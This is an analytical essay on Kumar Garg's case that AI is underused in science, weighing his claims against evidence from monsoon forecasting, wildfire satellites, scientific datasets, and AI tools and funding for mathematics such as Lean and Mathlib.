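# Kumar Garg on how AI can accelerate mathematics and scientific discovery

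## Kumar Garg and his claim that AI is underused in science

Kumar Garg is the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that raises money from wealthy donors and spends it on science and technology. He argues that artificial intelligence has improved much faster than efforts to apply it to hard scientific and social problems. He thinks modest sums, spent on datasets, tools and specialists, would close much of the gap.

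Garg came to science funding through policy rather than research. Born in Delhi, he moved to the United States in middle school, graduated from Dartmouth and earned a law degree at Yale, where he worked on a student-led lawsuit over Connecticut's school funding. In 2009 a fellowship took him to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science. He stayed for all eight years of the Obama administration, working under the office's deputy director, Tom Kalil. He started with math and science education and went on to advanced manufacturing, space and the BRAIN Initiative, a program to study hundreds or thousands of neurons at once. He then spent just over six years on science philanthropy with Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google. Garg and Kalil founded Renaissance, and Pathways to Progress' *Kumar Garg* dates its launch to May 2024.

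Garg has explained his views mostly in long interviews. The newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk published *R&D Renaissance with Kumar Garg* in September 2024 and *Can donors save science?* in June 2025. *Kumar Garg*, an episode of aiEDU Studios recorded in early 2025, has the fullest version of his case about AI. *Kumar Garg Funds Ideas That Are “Big, if True”*, from Issues in Science and Technology, is undated, but he says there that Renaissance is two years old, which puts it around 2026. The latest interview, *The ARPA for Philanthropy* (Williams, 2026), is a May 2026 episode of the podcast The Other 80 and is mostly about health. Garg is speaking off the cuff in all of these, and some of his figures are imprecise.

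### The capability overhang

Garg uses the term "capability overhang" for the difference between what AI models can already do and what people use them for. He called it "massive" in early 2025 and "huge" that June. His explanation starts with the incentives of the people who build the models.

AI companies compete to release better general-purpose models, each with a list of benchmark scores. Garg told aiEDU that these releases imply the model will now find its way into real use, and he asks who is supposed to do that work. He says computer scientists mostly aren't doing it, because their profession rewards generality. A young biologist with a good idea struggles to get a hearing without a doctorate and a laboratory. Computer scientists have no such bias about age, but they admire whoever builds the thing that the most other people will build on. When asked about weather forecasting, these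 builders say that applications are "for the field".

The field, though, seldom has people who understand the models. Garg knows this best from education, where Renaissance runs a program that tries to match the results of intensive tutoring in middle-school math for under $1,000 a student. The program's seven teams looked for others to learn from and found almost nobody. Garg told ChinaTalk that the AI labs talked about education but had no in-house education teams that could help. Renaissance eventually recruited a machine-learning PhD with no background in schools, who took some time to learn the subject and then became one of the teams' most valued advisers. Garg also guessed that all the people who combine satellite images with AI to spot wildfires would fit in the recording room.

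Money is scarce for a different reason, which is that much applied work is a public good: many people benefit from it, but no single buyer has reason to pay for it. In a 2024 ChinaTalk interview, Garg gave an example from Michael Kremer, a Nobel Prize-winning economist who studies small farmers. If AI could predict the monsoon further ahead, farmers in India and elsewhere could time their harvests better and get more from their land. The total gain would be large, but no single farmer will fund the forecasting research. Similarly, there are too few mathematicians to make a market, which is partly why Renaissance has a fund for AI tools in mathematics. Universities don't reliably make up for the missing funding either. Garg told Issues in Science and Technology that a researcher's career depends on papers, so building a dataset or a tool for everyone else earns less credit than it should.

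He concludes from this that an extra dollar or an extra expert does more good in applying models than in improving them. People who build applications also benefit each time someone else pays to train a better model.

The number of people working on a problem isn't enough to support that conclusion. A field may be empty because the problem isn't worth much or because it can't be solved yet at any price, and in either case more money would do little. Garg's case therefore depends heavily on the public-goods step, which gives a reason for neglect other than low value. Where that reason holds, neglect is a sign of opportunity, but this has to be checked for each problem. Kremer's monsoon example passes because an economist can put a value on the forecast and explain why nobody is buying it. Another of Garg's examples, "Few people work on AI and road safety", is only a reason to look further.

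### Token prices and wildfire satellites

In the early 2025 recording, Garg supported the argument with two numerical examples. The first was the price of using a model, which AI companies charge by the token (a word or piece of a word). Garg said that a million tokens had cost $36 about 18 months earlier and now cost perhaps 18 cents. He called this a 500-fold improvement, though his figures work out to 200-fold.

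The slip doesn't weaken Garg's argument, because both figures are consistent with the price declines measured by the research group Epoch AI. A 200-fold fall in 18 months is about 34-fold a year, and a 500-fold fall is about 63-fold. Epoch AI tracked the price of reaching fixed scores on six benchmarks and found declines of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, including 40-fold for matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions.

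Since then the list price of the cheapest models has barely changed. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI cut GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, from $1 to 20 cents per million input tokens, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. That is about what Garg quoted a year and a half before, but it now buys a much newer model. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Price of Progress* that the price of any given level of performance has dropped remarkably fast, but much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models. So the price has fallen enormously for a laboratory whose problem an older model can handle, but much less, if at all, for one that needs the best model available.

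Cheap tokens also don't clearly show an overhang. They show that price is probably not what stops people from using AI, but they don't explain what does. The host of aiEDU Studios made nearly the same point to Garg. Most of the experts the host had consulted doubted that cheaper models would speed up adoption in schools, because large bureaucracies had trouble changing how they worked, and cost had not been the obstacle.

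Garg's second example was a plan someone had described to him for a satellite system that would detect any new fire on Earth within five minutes. It would pair a set of very small satellites with AI models and cost $40 million in total. When the host mentioned that GPT-4 had cost about $100 million to train, Garg said $40 million was too little to interest anyone building AI models, while people with a plan to catch wildfires early were still wondering how to raise it.

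A system of this kind now exists in part. FireSat is a planned constellation of about 50 satellites run by a nonprofit, Earth Fire Alliance. Its builder, Muon Space (2026), announced the launch of the first three operational satellites on July 7, 2026, and in September Earth Fire Alliance (2026) released their first pictures of active fires. The sensors can pick out a fire five meters across. Coverage is much further from what Garg described:

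| Stage of FireSat | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Three satellites, in orbit since July 2026 | Critical regions at least twice a day |
| Larger constellation, planned for 2029 | Any point on Earth within an hour |
| About 50 satellites, planned for the early 2030s | Any point on Earth every 20 minutes or less |

These figures come from Bezos Earth Fund (2026), which has put $26 million into the project. Google's charitable arm has given over $15 million, according to Google's *Three new satellites join the fight against wildfires*. Together these two gifts exceed $40 million, and they have helped buy three satellites. The schedule has also slipped. Masback (2025), in slides for Earth Fire Alliance, expected full operation in 2029. Garg heard the $40 million figure second-hand, and it assumed cheap launches on SpaceX's Starship rocket, so it describes a different design. Still, it looks far too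 low as an estimate of what fast global detection costs.

Garg was right that the idea deserved money, and it has received some. Greece used European Union recovery funds for its own system. ESA's *Hellenic Fire System satellites launched for Greece* (2026) describes Greece's four small satellites, launched in May, as the first national capability dedicated to detecting and tracking wildfires. Under Masback's plan for FireSat, donors pay for the first phase and governments for the rest, roughly as one would expect for a public good.

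The example is a weaker illustration of capability overhang than it first appears, though. In early 2025, firefighters lacked infrared sensors that passed overhead often enough, and no improvement in AI models could have made up for that. The comparison with GPT-4 is also flawed because it covers costs but not benefits. A general model has many uses, so $100 million may be a fair price for it even if $40 million for wildfire detection would be a bargain.

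### What the surprise of experts can show

Garg takes AI seriously because of a rule of thumb about hype, which is to compare how excited the public is with how excited the technical experts are. With cryptocurrency, he told aiEDU, people who understood the technology thought a shared ledger was useful but not very amazing, and the excitement came from those hoping to make money. In his view, the people closest to AI, including researchers who have left the companies and no longer have anything to sell, are more startled by its pace than people watching from a distance.

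Specialists' surprise is reasonable evidence about what models can do, because it means that progress beat the forecasts of the people best placed to make them, which is hard to attribute to marketing. But Garg relies on his impression of the people he talks to rather than a survey, and people who choose to work on AI were probably inclined to believe in it already. More importantly, an AI researcher astonished by a new model has no special knowledge of whether hydrologists could use it or what is stopping them. The rule supports the capability half of capability overhang, but the claim that scientists underuse those capabilities needs separate evidence.

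### Whether general models will do the applied work themselves

If the experts are right about the pace of AI progress, models may soon do the applied work themselves, with a scientist only describing the task. That would weaken Garg's case, because money spent now on specialists and custom tools would be wasted. In early 2025 Garg limited his claim to "the next couple years", and most of that time has passed.

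The labs have also moved into science. For *The Three Forms of Scientific Intelligence*, Lubroth (2026) interviewed Pushmeet Kohli, who runs Google DeepMind's science unit. The unit built AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and works on fusion, weather, materials and mathematics. It has a biology laboratory and is building an automated one for materials. So "that's for the field" is a poor description of at least one leading lab. Kohli says the unit is now looking more at general agents, meant to speed up research of any kind rather than solve one problem. Such an agent can tabulate results from the literature in a few hours, a task that might once have taken a PhD student two years.

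Yet Kohli's unit takes on only about two new problems a year, or fewer than twenty over its eight or nine years. He says this is because it takes a lot of work to define a problem crisply and decide how to measure progress on it. Researchers in the area must also agree that a solution would be transformative, that it will come eventually, and that it is more than five to ten years away. DeepMind must then believe that it can solve the problem in a half or a third of that time. Many of the problems Garg cares about would fail that test. For example, a tool that screens small children for dyslexia by listening to them speak might be well worth building even if no one thought it would transform a science. DeepMind's criteria leave many problems for other funders, at least until the general agents can take on such problems with little help.

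Kohli thinks even very capable agents would leave some bottlenecks. He expects AI to do more and more of the work of solving a problem, so that the pace depends on choosing problems and checking answers. If so, the objection applies most to custom software, which a better general model may replace within a year or two, and hardly at all to missing measurements. AlphaFold depended on biology's good public data on protein structures. Kohli told Lubroth that no data of that scale and quality exists for whole cells, and that the existing data varies so much that models struggle to learn from it. He wants much more investment in curated cell data. A better general model would not remove that need, though automated laboratories might make it cheaper to meet.

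## Choosing a field and finding what it lacks

To find out what a field lacks, Garg interviews the researchers in it. He described most of his method to ChinaTalk in September 2024. Combined with what he has said in later interviews, it has four steps:

1. Ask researchers what would make their whole field move faster.
2. Ask them to describe the dataset they dream of having.
3. Ask why that dataset doesn't exist.
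4. Work back from the dataset to what it would cost, who could build it and who might pay.

The first question is harder than it looks, because researchers learn to pitch their own next project. Garg told Issues in Science and Technology about a survey of scientists who had applied to Fast Grants, a program that gave out research money quickly during the COVID pandemic. Almost half, he said, would change their research direction a lot if their existing funding were unrestricted. He takes this to mean that scientists leave their most ambitious ideas out of grant applications. He may be right, but a scientist who wants to change direction doesn't necessarily want to build something for everybody else.

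### Why he starts with datasets

Researchers get little credit for building shared datasets, so useful ones are likely to go unbuilt, and asking which datasets are missing is a quick way to find gaps. In *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, Channing and Ghosh (2025) also complain that hiring and tenure decisions give this work too little credit. They add that most models are soon replaced by slightly better ones, while a dataset can support research for decades. One of their examples is the Protein Data Bank, the open archive used to train AlphaFold. It started in 1971 with seven protein structures and now holds more than 230,000.

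The third question is the most useful for finding what a field lacks. Garg told ChinaTalk in June 2025 that about twenty minutes into a conversation with a researcher, he will ask why the field is stuck on some point, then realize that a single standard dataset might solve the problem. When he asks why nobody has it, the researcher explains that the data is locked up somewhere. That answer affects the budget, because opening up existing data will usually cost less than taking new measurements.

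Garg's time in government also taught him to ask why the agency responsible for an area hasn't funded an idea that seems promising. Sometimes the agency already funds something similar. He told ChinaTalk about a health investor who didn't know of a National Institutes of Health (NIH) program for small businesses. By Garg's figures, that program puts about $2 billion into early-stage health care, as much as venture capital does.

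Renaissance Philanthropy has since put these questions to applicants in *AI for Science Datasets*, a call for proposals issued with the UK government's science department, with a deadline of January 10, 2026. Applicants had four pages to explain what problem the data would solve, why nobody had created it, what it would cost and who could do the work. They also had to propose a small test to pass before anyone spent heavily, a plan for upkeep and a way to score models trained on the data. The largest prize was £5,000, plus help finding collaborators and funders, so the competition is for finding ideas and doesn't pay for the datasets. Renaissance also sponsored AI4Science Community's *Dataset Proposal Competition*, which had a $10,000 prize pool.

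### Brain data that fits no grant

Garg gives two reasons why a worthwhile project may have no funder. On the supply side, researchers know what they want to build, but the system undervalues that kind of work. On the demand side, nobody is asking for the project because nobody has worked out what it would be worth.

Garg's supply-side example came from a conversation he'd had on the day of the 2024 interview. Tools for studying the brain that hadn't existed three to five years earlier could now produce a dataset covering the whole brain of a model organism, a species such as the mouse or fruit fly that many laboratories study. The project was too big for one laboratory's grant, too small for a university fundraising campaign, and outside the awards that NIH makes to individual investigators. Renaissance looks for such mid-scale projects, which last three to five years. The ChinaTalk host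 put their cost at $10 million to $30 million, and Garg didn't dispute the figure.

Government funding has begun to address this gap but hasn't filled it. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has announced a program to improve existing research datasets, many of which AI systems can't readily use. According to Boston University's *NSF Launches the AI Enabled Scientific Discovery Program* (2026), the foundation expects to make 5 to 10 awards of up to $5 million and 10 to 20 of up to $2 million. Even the largest award would be half the minimum for the mid-scale range. The program is also better suited to improving existing data than to recording a brain that nobody has recorded yet.

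Garg explains well why the brain dataset has no funder but says much less about why it should have one. He doesn't name the organism, the price or a question about the brain that the data would answer. Channing and Ghosh write that scientific datasets often contain many measurements of few subjects, a difficulty that could apply here. A typical cancer study might cover 10,000 genes in 100 patients, and models tend to predict poorly from such data. A whole-brain dataset would have plenty of neurons but probably few animals, so its value to AI would depend on whether a model had to learn from the neurons or the animals.

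### What monsoon forecasts have delivered in India

The demand-side example is Kremer's monsoon forecast. Garg says that once somebody has written down what the forecast would be worth to small farmers, it is clear that somebody should pay for it.

The forecasts did get funding, and PxD's *Monsoon onset forecast dissemination to farmers in India* describes two rounds of sending them out. In 2024 PxD, a nonprofit that sends advice to farmers' phones, ran a pilot with 9.45 million farmers in five states. In May and June 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted AI forecasts to about 38 million farmers in 13 states, two to four weeks before the rains were due.

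A University of Chicago team produced the 2025 forecasts. It blended the AI models that best predicted the monsoon with historical rainfall records from the India Meteorological Department, the national weather office, according to the university's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*. That year the monsoon stopped moving north for 20 days. PxD's *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers* reports that the blended model predicted the pause. These forecasts were mainly useful for planting, whereas Garg had talked about harvesting before the rains came. Google's *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* lists the choices they informed, such as when to plant, whether to buy more seed and whether to switch crops.

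It is less clear how much farmers gained. Kremer, who helps run the Chicago initiative that made the forecasts, projects that such forecasts likely generate more than $100 for farmers for each dollar the government invests. *How AI Weather Forecasts Are Transforming Farming In Telangana* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports a World Bank finding that AI forecasts saved small farmers in the state up to $560.

Randomized trials give better evidence, and their results are mixed. The Innovation Commission (2025), a group based at the University of Chicago, summarizes three studies:

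| Study | What farmers received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Burlig and colleagues, 2025 | Monsoon forecast | Farmers who had expected a shorter season than the forecast spent 34% more before harvest, and those who had expected a longer one adjusted the other way |
| Colombia, 2019 | Texts with weather forecasts and prices | Labor costs fell by over $103 per farmer, but the estimate is imprecise |
| Maharashtra, India | Texts with weather and market information | No change in behavior |

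Farmers do act on forecasts in some circumstances, but a text message may not be enough to make them. The Maharashtra result is worrying for a program that relied on texts, although PxD worked with farmers to make its messages clear. But texts are cheap, and an average gain of one dollar per farmer would total $38 million. Kremer's ratio could therefore be right even if most recipients ignored the message.

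The funding followed the path Garg hopes for, in which donors start something early and governments take it further. AIM for Scale, an initiative backed by the Gates Foundation and the United Arab Emirates, paid part of the cost, and the ministry sent the messages. *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that the weather office launched its own AI monsoon model in May 2026. PxD does not name Renaissance among its partners for the 2025 rollout, so the credit goes to the reasoning Garg borrowed from Kremer rather than to his organization.

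But forecasting has not solved the farmers' problem. In 2026 the weather office predicted that the monsoon would reach the southern state of Kerala five days early, but the rains were delayed, and erratic in June. In *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’*, Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth (2026) blame the threat to small farmers' crops on weak local advice as well as the weather, and on limited irrigation, which a better national forecast would not improve.

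### Which of his fields come with a reason

Across his interviews, Garg names five scientific fields where AI could do more. A full argument for any of them would explain how AI or data would help and why nobody has paid for it yet. He explains both for three of the five.

| Field | How AI or data would help | Why it lacks money |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Earlier monsoon forecasts let farmers time their work | No single farmer will pay |
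| Neuroscience | New tools could record a whole brain | Too big for a laboratory grant, too small for a university campaign |
| Mathematics | Tools could let hundreds of mathematicians work on one problem | Too few mathematicians to make a market |
| Wildfire detection | Satellites and models could spot a fire within minutes | Only that money and talent go to building models |
| Biology | No mechanism given | Only that nobody spends as much on biology models as on general ones |

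The neuroscience entry has little substance, for the reasons above. Garg uses biology only as an example. He told aiEDU that nobody was spending $100 million on the next biology model, but that doesn't explain what such a model would do or whether suitable data exists to train it. Kohli's complaint that cell data is poor is a better argument for funding biology than any Garg offers.

### Using AI to search for projects

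Garg's method is slow, and it depends on judgment that he finds hard to put into words. New staff learn it by sitting in on his calls. In June 2025 he told ChinaTalk that Renaissance already used AI for routine work, such as handling grantee reports, researching a possible funding topic and suggesting scientists who might apply. He said AI was "still far away" from helping with anything high-stakes, and that current models weren't very good with information about people.

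By May 2026 Garg had a proposal for giving AI more information about current research. He told Williams that researchers could each keep an "open notebook" of their projects, experiments and ideas. A funder could then use an agent, an AI system that carries out a task with little supervision, to read the notebooks and discover people's work. This could help because much of what Garg learns in interviews never appears in a journal. But an open notebook is a public good, and keeping it up to date earns a scientist no more credit than building a dataset does. A scientist who posts an unfinished idea may also lose it to a competitor. Judging by Garg's account of academic careers, few researchers would keep a notebook unless funders rewarded them for it.

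In June 2026 Renaissance announced Overhang, its AI system for researching what to fund. The system first searches widely and lists up to thousands of possible interventions for a problem. With advice from an expert, it then studies the most promising ones in depth, estimates their impact and cost-effectiveness, and writes technical reports. The whole process takes days. Renaissance Philanthropy's *A Trillion-Dollar Industry Deserves a Better Engine* describes three trials:

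- On crop losses from rodents, Overhang drew on more than 80 peer-reviewed sources and estimated losses by species and region.
- On potassium-enriched salt, which may prevent heart disease, it produced three funding strategies with a cost per life saved for each.
- On Arctic sea ice, it ranked possible interventions by the area of ice they might save each year. The results overlapped significantly with a report that climate experts had spent months on.

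Renaissance Philanthropy acknowledges that Overhang has poor judgment, that its output varies, and that its estimates look more precise than they are. It also acknowledges that Overhang tends to favor conventional ideas that already have funding, a serious problem for an organization that wants neglected ones. The sea-ice result is encouraging, but a system with that bias would also tend to agree with experts. A harder test would be whether Overhang can find a good project that the experts had missed.

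Overhang doesn't reverse what Garg said in 2025, because people still make the funding decisions. It also covers only part of his method. All three trials start from a problem and estimate what solving it would be worth, much as Kremer did with the monsoon. None of them involves working out what dataset a field lacks or why, and published papers often won't contain the answer.

### Instruments that machines can operate

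Researchers may not know at the start exactly what a useful model should aim for, so a fixed dataset may turn out to contain the wrong measurements. In Renaissance Philanthropy's *Common Task Method*, a guide to organizing research around shared problems, senior adviser Mike Frumkin argues that the ability to generate new data is worth more than any static dataset.

That is one argument for automated laboratories, where robots run experiments and AI helps choose the next one. Public and private funders committed nearly $2 billion to such laboratories in 2025, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Unlocking the AI for Science Revolution* (2026). This February press release announced a call for new scientific instruments, backed by more than 25 researchers from the US, UK, Canada and Japan. They say most instruments are designed for human operators, so laboratories have to improvise ways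 for robots to use them. They want instruments that have open data and software control, that robots can physically handle, and whose parts laboratories can rearrange. Renaissance was considering a fund to develop them.

The call is the organization's position. Its lead author is Charles Yang of Renaissance, and the press release quotes Kalil, not Garg. The public-goods argument also applies to only part of the call. With $2 billion going into automated laboratories, manufacturers have a commercial reason to build machines that robots can use. They have much less reason to adopt open controls, because these would make it easier for customers to switch to a competitor. Donors would probably do more good by paying for shared standards than for the machines.

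Renaissance Philanthropy takes a similar view of software. Its *Funding the Future of Science* says that AI, large datasets and laboratory automation could speed up discovery, but only with open infrastructure. On May 4, 2026, the organization announced its Open Source for Science Fund, listed in its *Insights* under a headline about powering "AI-Driven Discovery".

### When a new dataset is not enough

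Channing and Ghosh agree with Garg about careers, and they too find that computer scientists and specialists in other fields struggle to work together, partly because the two groups want different things from a model. But they identify barriers that a new dataset wouldn't remove and could make worse.

One problem is fragmentation. Combining nine files from a cancer imaging archive took 329.5 hours over six months, and only 41 data fields appeared in three or more of the files. A funder who pays for another dataset in its own format adds to this problem. Channing and Ghosh recommend simple common formats because researchers have abandoned elaborate ones before. In genetics, one standard was so complex that the field replaced it with a spreadsheet.

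A field also needs an agreed way to tell whether a model works. Channing and Ghosh give much of the credit for AlphaFold to CASP, a contest that John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis started in 1994. Every two years, research groups predict the shapes of proteins before the experimental answers come out. AlphaFold's breakthrough came at the 2020 contest. A funder who asked Garg's dream-dataset question would have been led to the Protein Data Bank but not necessarily to CASP. Renaissance's UK call improves on that question by asking applicants to consider CASP-style competitions. Monsoon forecasts can be checked against when the rain arrives, but a whole-brain dataset has no obvious equivalent test. Channing and Ghosh argue mostly from successes, however. They don't examine fields that had both data and a contest but made little progress, and they call for such comparisons themselves.

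Channing and Ghosh disagree with Garg about priorities. He thinks computer scientists care too much about generality, while they want funders to favor computing problems that many sciences share over many separate applications. Better methods for solving the equations of fluid flow, for example, would help with weather, fusion and aircraft design. A funder who interviews one field at a time could easily miss a problem like that. The monsoon project suggests that the right choice depends on how far the general work has advanced. The Chicago team could start from capable weather models others had built, so a little applied work achieved a lot. Where no such model exists yet, Channing and Ghosh's advice looks better.

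Maintaining datasets is the hardest barrier for Renaissance's approach. The Protein Data Bank has needed expert curators and steady funding for more than fifty years, and the National Institutes of Health supported CASP from 1994 to 2025. Channing and Ghosh note that research grants favor new work over maintenance. Renaissance's funds typically last three to five years, which may be long enough to create a dataset but not to keep it useful. The UK call asked applicants how they would maintain their data and whether an existing database could accept it. If no existing database can, the dataset needs a long-term funder before anyone starts collecting it.

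## Building tools and data: the case of mathematics

Mathematics was one of the first fields in which Renaissance raised money to build what it thought was missing. It is also the field where events have tested Garg's claims most severely.

Garg made the case for building AI tools for mathematicians to aiEDU in early 2025. He started with how mathematicians spend their time and asked what could be added to AI tools to help them. His ideas included letting hundreds of mathematicians work on a single problem together and making people like the Fields Medal winner Terence Tao more productive. He sees a role for donors because mathematicians are too few to make a market. The public would benefit, he said, because mathematicians could solve the theorems that "power the internet or power cyber".

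That last step needs more support than he gives it, and he names no theorem. The most obvious link is encryption, much of which relies on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, such as factoring very large numbers. New mathematics could show that an encryption method is safe or provide a way to break one. The tools may help security more directly, because software that checks proofs can also check that a program does what its author intended.

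### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language mixed with symbols. They skip steps they expect readers to fill in, and rely on other experts to catch mistakes. That makes large collaborations difficult, since somebody has to check everyone's work.

Formalization means rewriting mathematics in a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean is one such language, together with the program that does the checking. This is a complete Lean proof that the sum of two even whole numbers is even:

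```
theorem sum_even (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

The first line states the theorem that if a and b are even, so is a + b. "Even" here means that a number equals some whole number added to itself. The second line takes a number m with a = m + m, and the third takes a number n with b = n + n. The last line gives m + n as the number that equals a + b when added to itself, and "omega", a built-in procedure for simple arithmetic, confirms it. If the last line had m + 1 instead, Lean would report an error.

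In practice, nobody needs to write this proof, because it is already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of formalized mathematics. A user can replace the last three lines with one that cites the library. Mathlib holds on the order of 100,000 results, according to MIT News' *MIT affiliates win AI for Math grants to accelerate mathematical discovery*. New proofs build on these results much as a new paper cites old theorems.

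This makes Garg's idea of having hundreds of people work on one problem practical. An organizer can split a theorem into small statements, give each to a different person or AI model, and accept any proof that passes the check without having to trust the contributor. But someone still has to read the definitions and the final statement, because Lean can't check whether they match what people intended. If the library defined "even" incorrectly, for example, Lean would still accept proofs that were valid under that definition.

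### What the donors paid for

The main donors are XTX Markets, an algorithmic trading firm, and its founder, Alex Gerko. Low (2024) reported in *Renaissance Philanthropy and XTX Markets Launch $9 million AI for Mathematics Fund* that the AI for Math Fund launched in December 2024 with $9.2 million and offered grants of up to $1 million per project. The fund had nearly doubled by September 2025, when Renaissance Philanthropy announced $18 million in grants to 29 projects, an average of about $620,000 each.

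In March 2026 Renaissance Philanthropy announced another $13.5 million, which brought the total to $31.5 million. Of the new money, $10.5 million was for a second round of grants and $3 million for micro-grants and other ways of building up the field. Decisions on the second round were due in August 2026, but Renaissance doesn't appear to have published the winners.

The fund looks for projects that probably wouldn't happen otherwise and that could advance the whole field. It has three purposes:

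- to develop open-source tools of production quality, meaning reliable enough for everyday use;
- to make the datasets used for training AI models larger, more varied and better;
- to make tools easier to use, so that mathematicians adopt them.

Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund* also requires winners to make all their code, data and research open to everyone. This makes the funded work a public good, though it also lets AI companies use it for free.

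Some of the grants fit Garg's argument better than others. One connects Lean to Macaulay2, a program for calculations in algebra. This kind of work earns academics little credit and has few potential customers, so donors may well be the only people willing to pay for it. Another grant went to Raghu Meka of UCLA and Pravesh Kothari of Princeton, who are developing search methods for discovering proofs automatically, according to UCLA. AI companies also want to automate proof discovery and have far more money to spend on it. A grant in this area could still be worthwhile if it backs an approach the companies have overlooked.

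Gerko also gave $10 million outside the fund. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko* reports that Lean's developers and Mathlib each received half. Lean's developers work as a focused research organization, a temporary independent team that builds one thing for a whole field, and are using their half to let mathematicians work with Lean in more natural language. Mathlib's half was used to create the Mathlib Initiative, which Renaissance houses.

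Mathlib had relied on volunteers to review each addition, and they couldn't keep up as the library grew. The initiative hires professional reviewers and builds software to speed up their work. Research grants seldom cover this kind of upkeep, so it may be the most useful thing the donors did. It was also fairly cheap at $5 million, half the cost of the smallest mid-scale projects that Garg says go unfunded. But a single gift can't pay reviewers indefinitely, so Mathlib will eventually need another source of money.

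### Linking a number theory database to Mathlib

One of the first 29 grants went to David Roe and Andrew Sutherland of MIT and Chris Birkbeck of the University of East Anglia. Roe and Sutherland are managing editors of the L-Functions and Modular Forms Database, an online encyclopedia of number theory. It contains more than a billion concrete statements, roughly 10,000 for every result in Mathlib. Many are about elliptic curves, which have equations such as y² = x³ − x. The database records, for example, which points on a curve have whole numbers or fractions as coordinates.

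Lean users had no convenient way to draw on these facts. Computers had spent thousands of processor-years calculating them, but hardly any of the facts had formal proofs, and formalizing a billion of them in advance would be hopeless. According to MIT News, Roe says this isn't necessary, because someone searching for a proof may want to look through an enormous number of facts, but the finished proof will use only a few.

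The team therefore plans to write formal definitions of the objects in the database, starting with elliptic curves, number fields and modular forms. It will then build a way to search the database from inside Mathlib. A search would return facts as statements that nobody has yet proved formally. A mathematician or an AI agent could use one of these facts in an argument and formalize the fact only if the argument worked.

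Sutherland illustrates this with Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A crucial step depends on the fact that only finitely many points on a curve called X₀(15) have fractions as coordinates, and that none of them corresponds to a semistable elliptic curve, the type Wiles's proof was about. Algebra software confirms this easily, but Sutherland says nobody could realistically prove it with pencil and paper, and it isn't necessarily easy to formalize either. With the new link, someone formalizing Wiles's proof could take the fact from the database, finish the rest of the argument and return to that fact later.

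This convenience is risky, because anything can be proved from a false assumption. One wrong entry in the database could make a chain of formal reasoning worthless. Lean can list the unproved assumptions behind a theorem, so careful users will know what they still have to prove.

The grant would clearly have succeeded if someone produced a formal proof that began with a database search and ended with no unproved assumptions. An earlier sign of success would be mathematicians outside the team using the search. In its March 2026 announcement, Renaissance Philanthropy called the project part of the field's "critical infrastructure" but reported no results from it.

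There is already some evidence that the database itself is valuable. Number theorists had long organized elliptic curves by a whole number called the conductor. That choice was crucial when researchers used machine learning to discover "murmurations", an unexpected wavelike pattern in data about the curves. Nobody had built the database for this purpose, so the discovery supports Garg's view that a good shared dataset can be useful in ways its builders didn't plan.

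### How much AI sped up mathematics in 2026

In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to solve ten research-level questions with their AI models, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). By the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, AI systems were producing proofs and finding links between distant areas of mathematics. They had also solved a few problems that had stumped mathematicians for decades, as Quanta Magazine's *What Is Math For in the Age of AI?* reports.

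A journalist at Quanta Magazine had expected AI to have a few niche uses in mathematics. After months of reporting in late 2025 and early 2026, the journalist concluded that AI would fundamentally change the field, and wrote in September that the scale of that change had become clearer over the summer.

Garg's claim that AI could greatly speed up mathematics has therefore held up well. But solutions to a few long-standing problems don't show how much faster ordinary research has become, or whether the internet or anyone's security has benefited.

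AI systems are now also producing proofs themselves, whereas Garg emphasized tools that would help hundreds of mathematicians work together.

### Whether donors had to pay for the tools

It is harder to show that mathematics needed donor-funded tools to get this far. The main evidence is the tools' role in checking proofs. Human referees would struggle to keep up with AI systems that produce proofs in large numbers, but Lean can check any formalized proof.

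However, Lean began at Microsoft Research in 2013, and volunteers had built most of Mathlib before Gerko's gift and the fund's first grants. The donations improved a system that already worked, and there is no clear evidence that this year's results depended on them.

A large AI company could probably afford to build its own proof checker, but mathematicians would have less reason to trust a checker the company controlled. An open checker that no AI company owns becomes more valuable as these companies announce more results, but no single company has much reason to maintain it for the others. This is a better argument for donations than the one Garg gave in 2025.

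Garg argued that mathematicians are too few to make a market. He was right about them as customers, but companies have invested in mathematics to improve their AI models. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians are leaving universities for OpenAI, Google and start-ups such as Harmonic and Axiom Math. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University told the magazine that companies see the combination of machine learning and mathematical precision as the key to general intelligence.

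Some of these companies are building the same kinds of tools as the fund's grantees. Ken Ono, a mathematician who joined Axiom, told Physics Today that the company is working on tools that turn informal proofs into Lean. Formalization took a lot of work when Roe and Sutherland won their grant for the database project. If AI makes it easy, being able to postpone it will matter less, though the database's billion facts would still be useful to search.

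Companies have been slower to pay for work that helps everyone make sense of the results. In October 2026 the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians adapt to AI. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic are also backing the effort, which will pay mathematicians to evaluate research produced by AI. There is a lot to evaluate, since OpenAI's own collection listed 719 manuscripts. But Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) describes OpenAI's contribution as a response to a backlash from mathematicians, so the contribution is weak evidence that companies would pay for such work unprompted.

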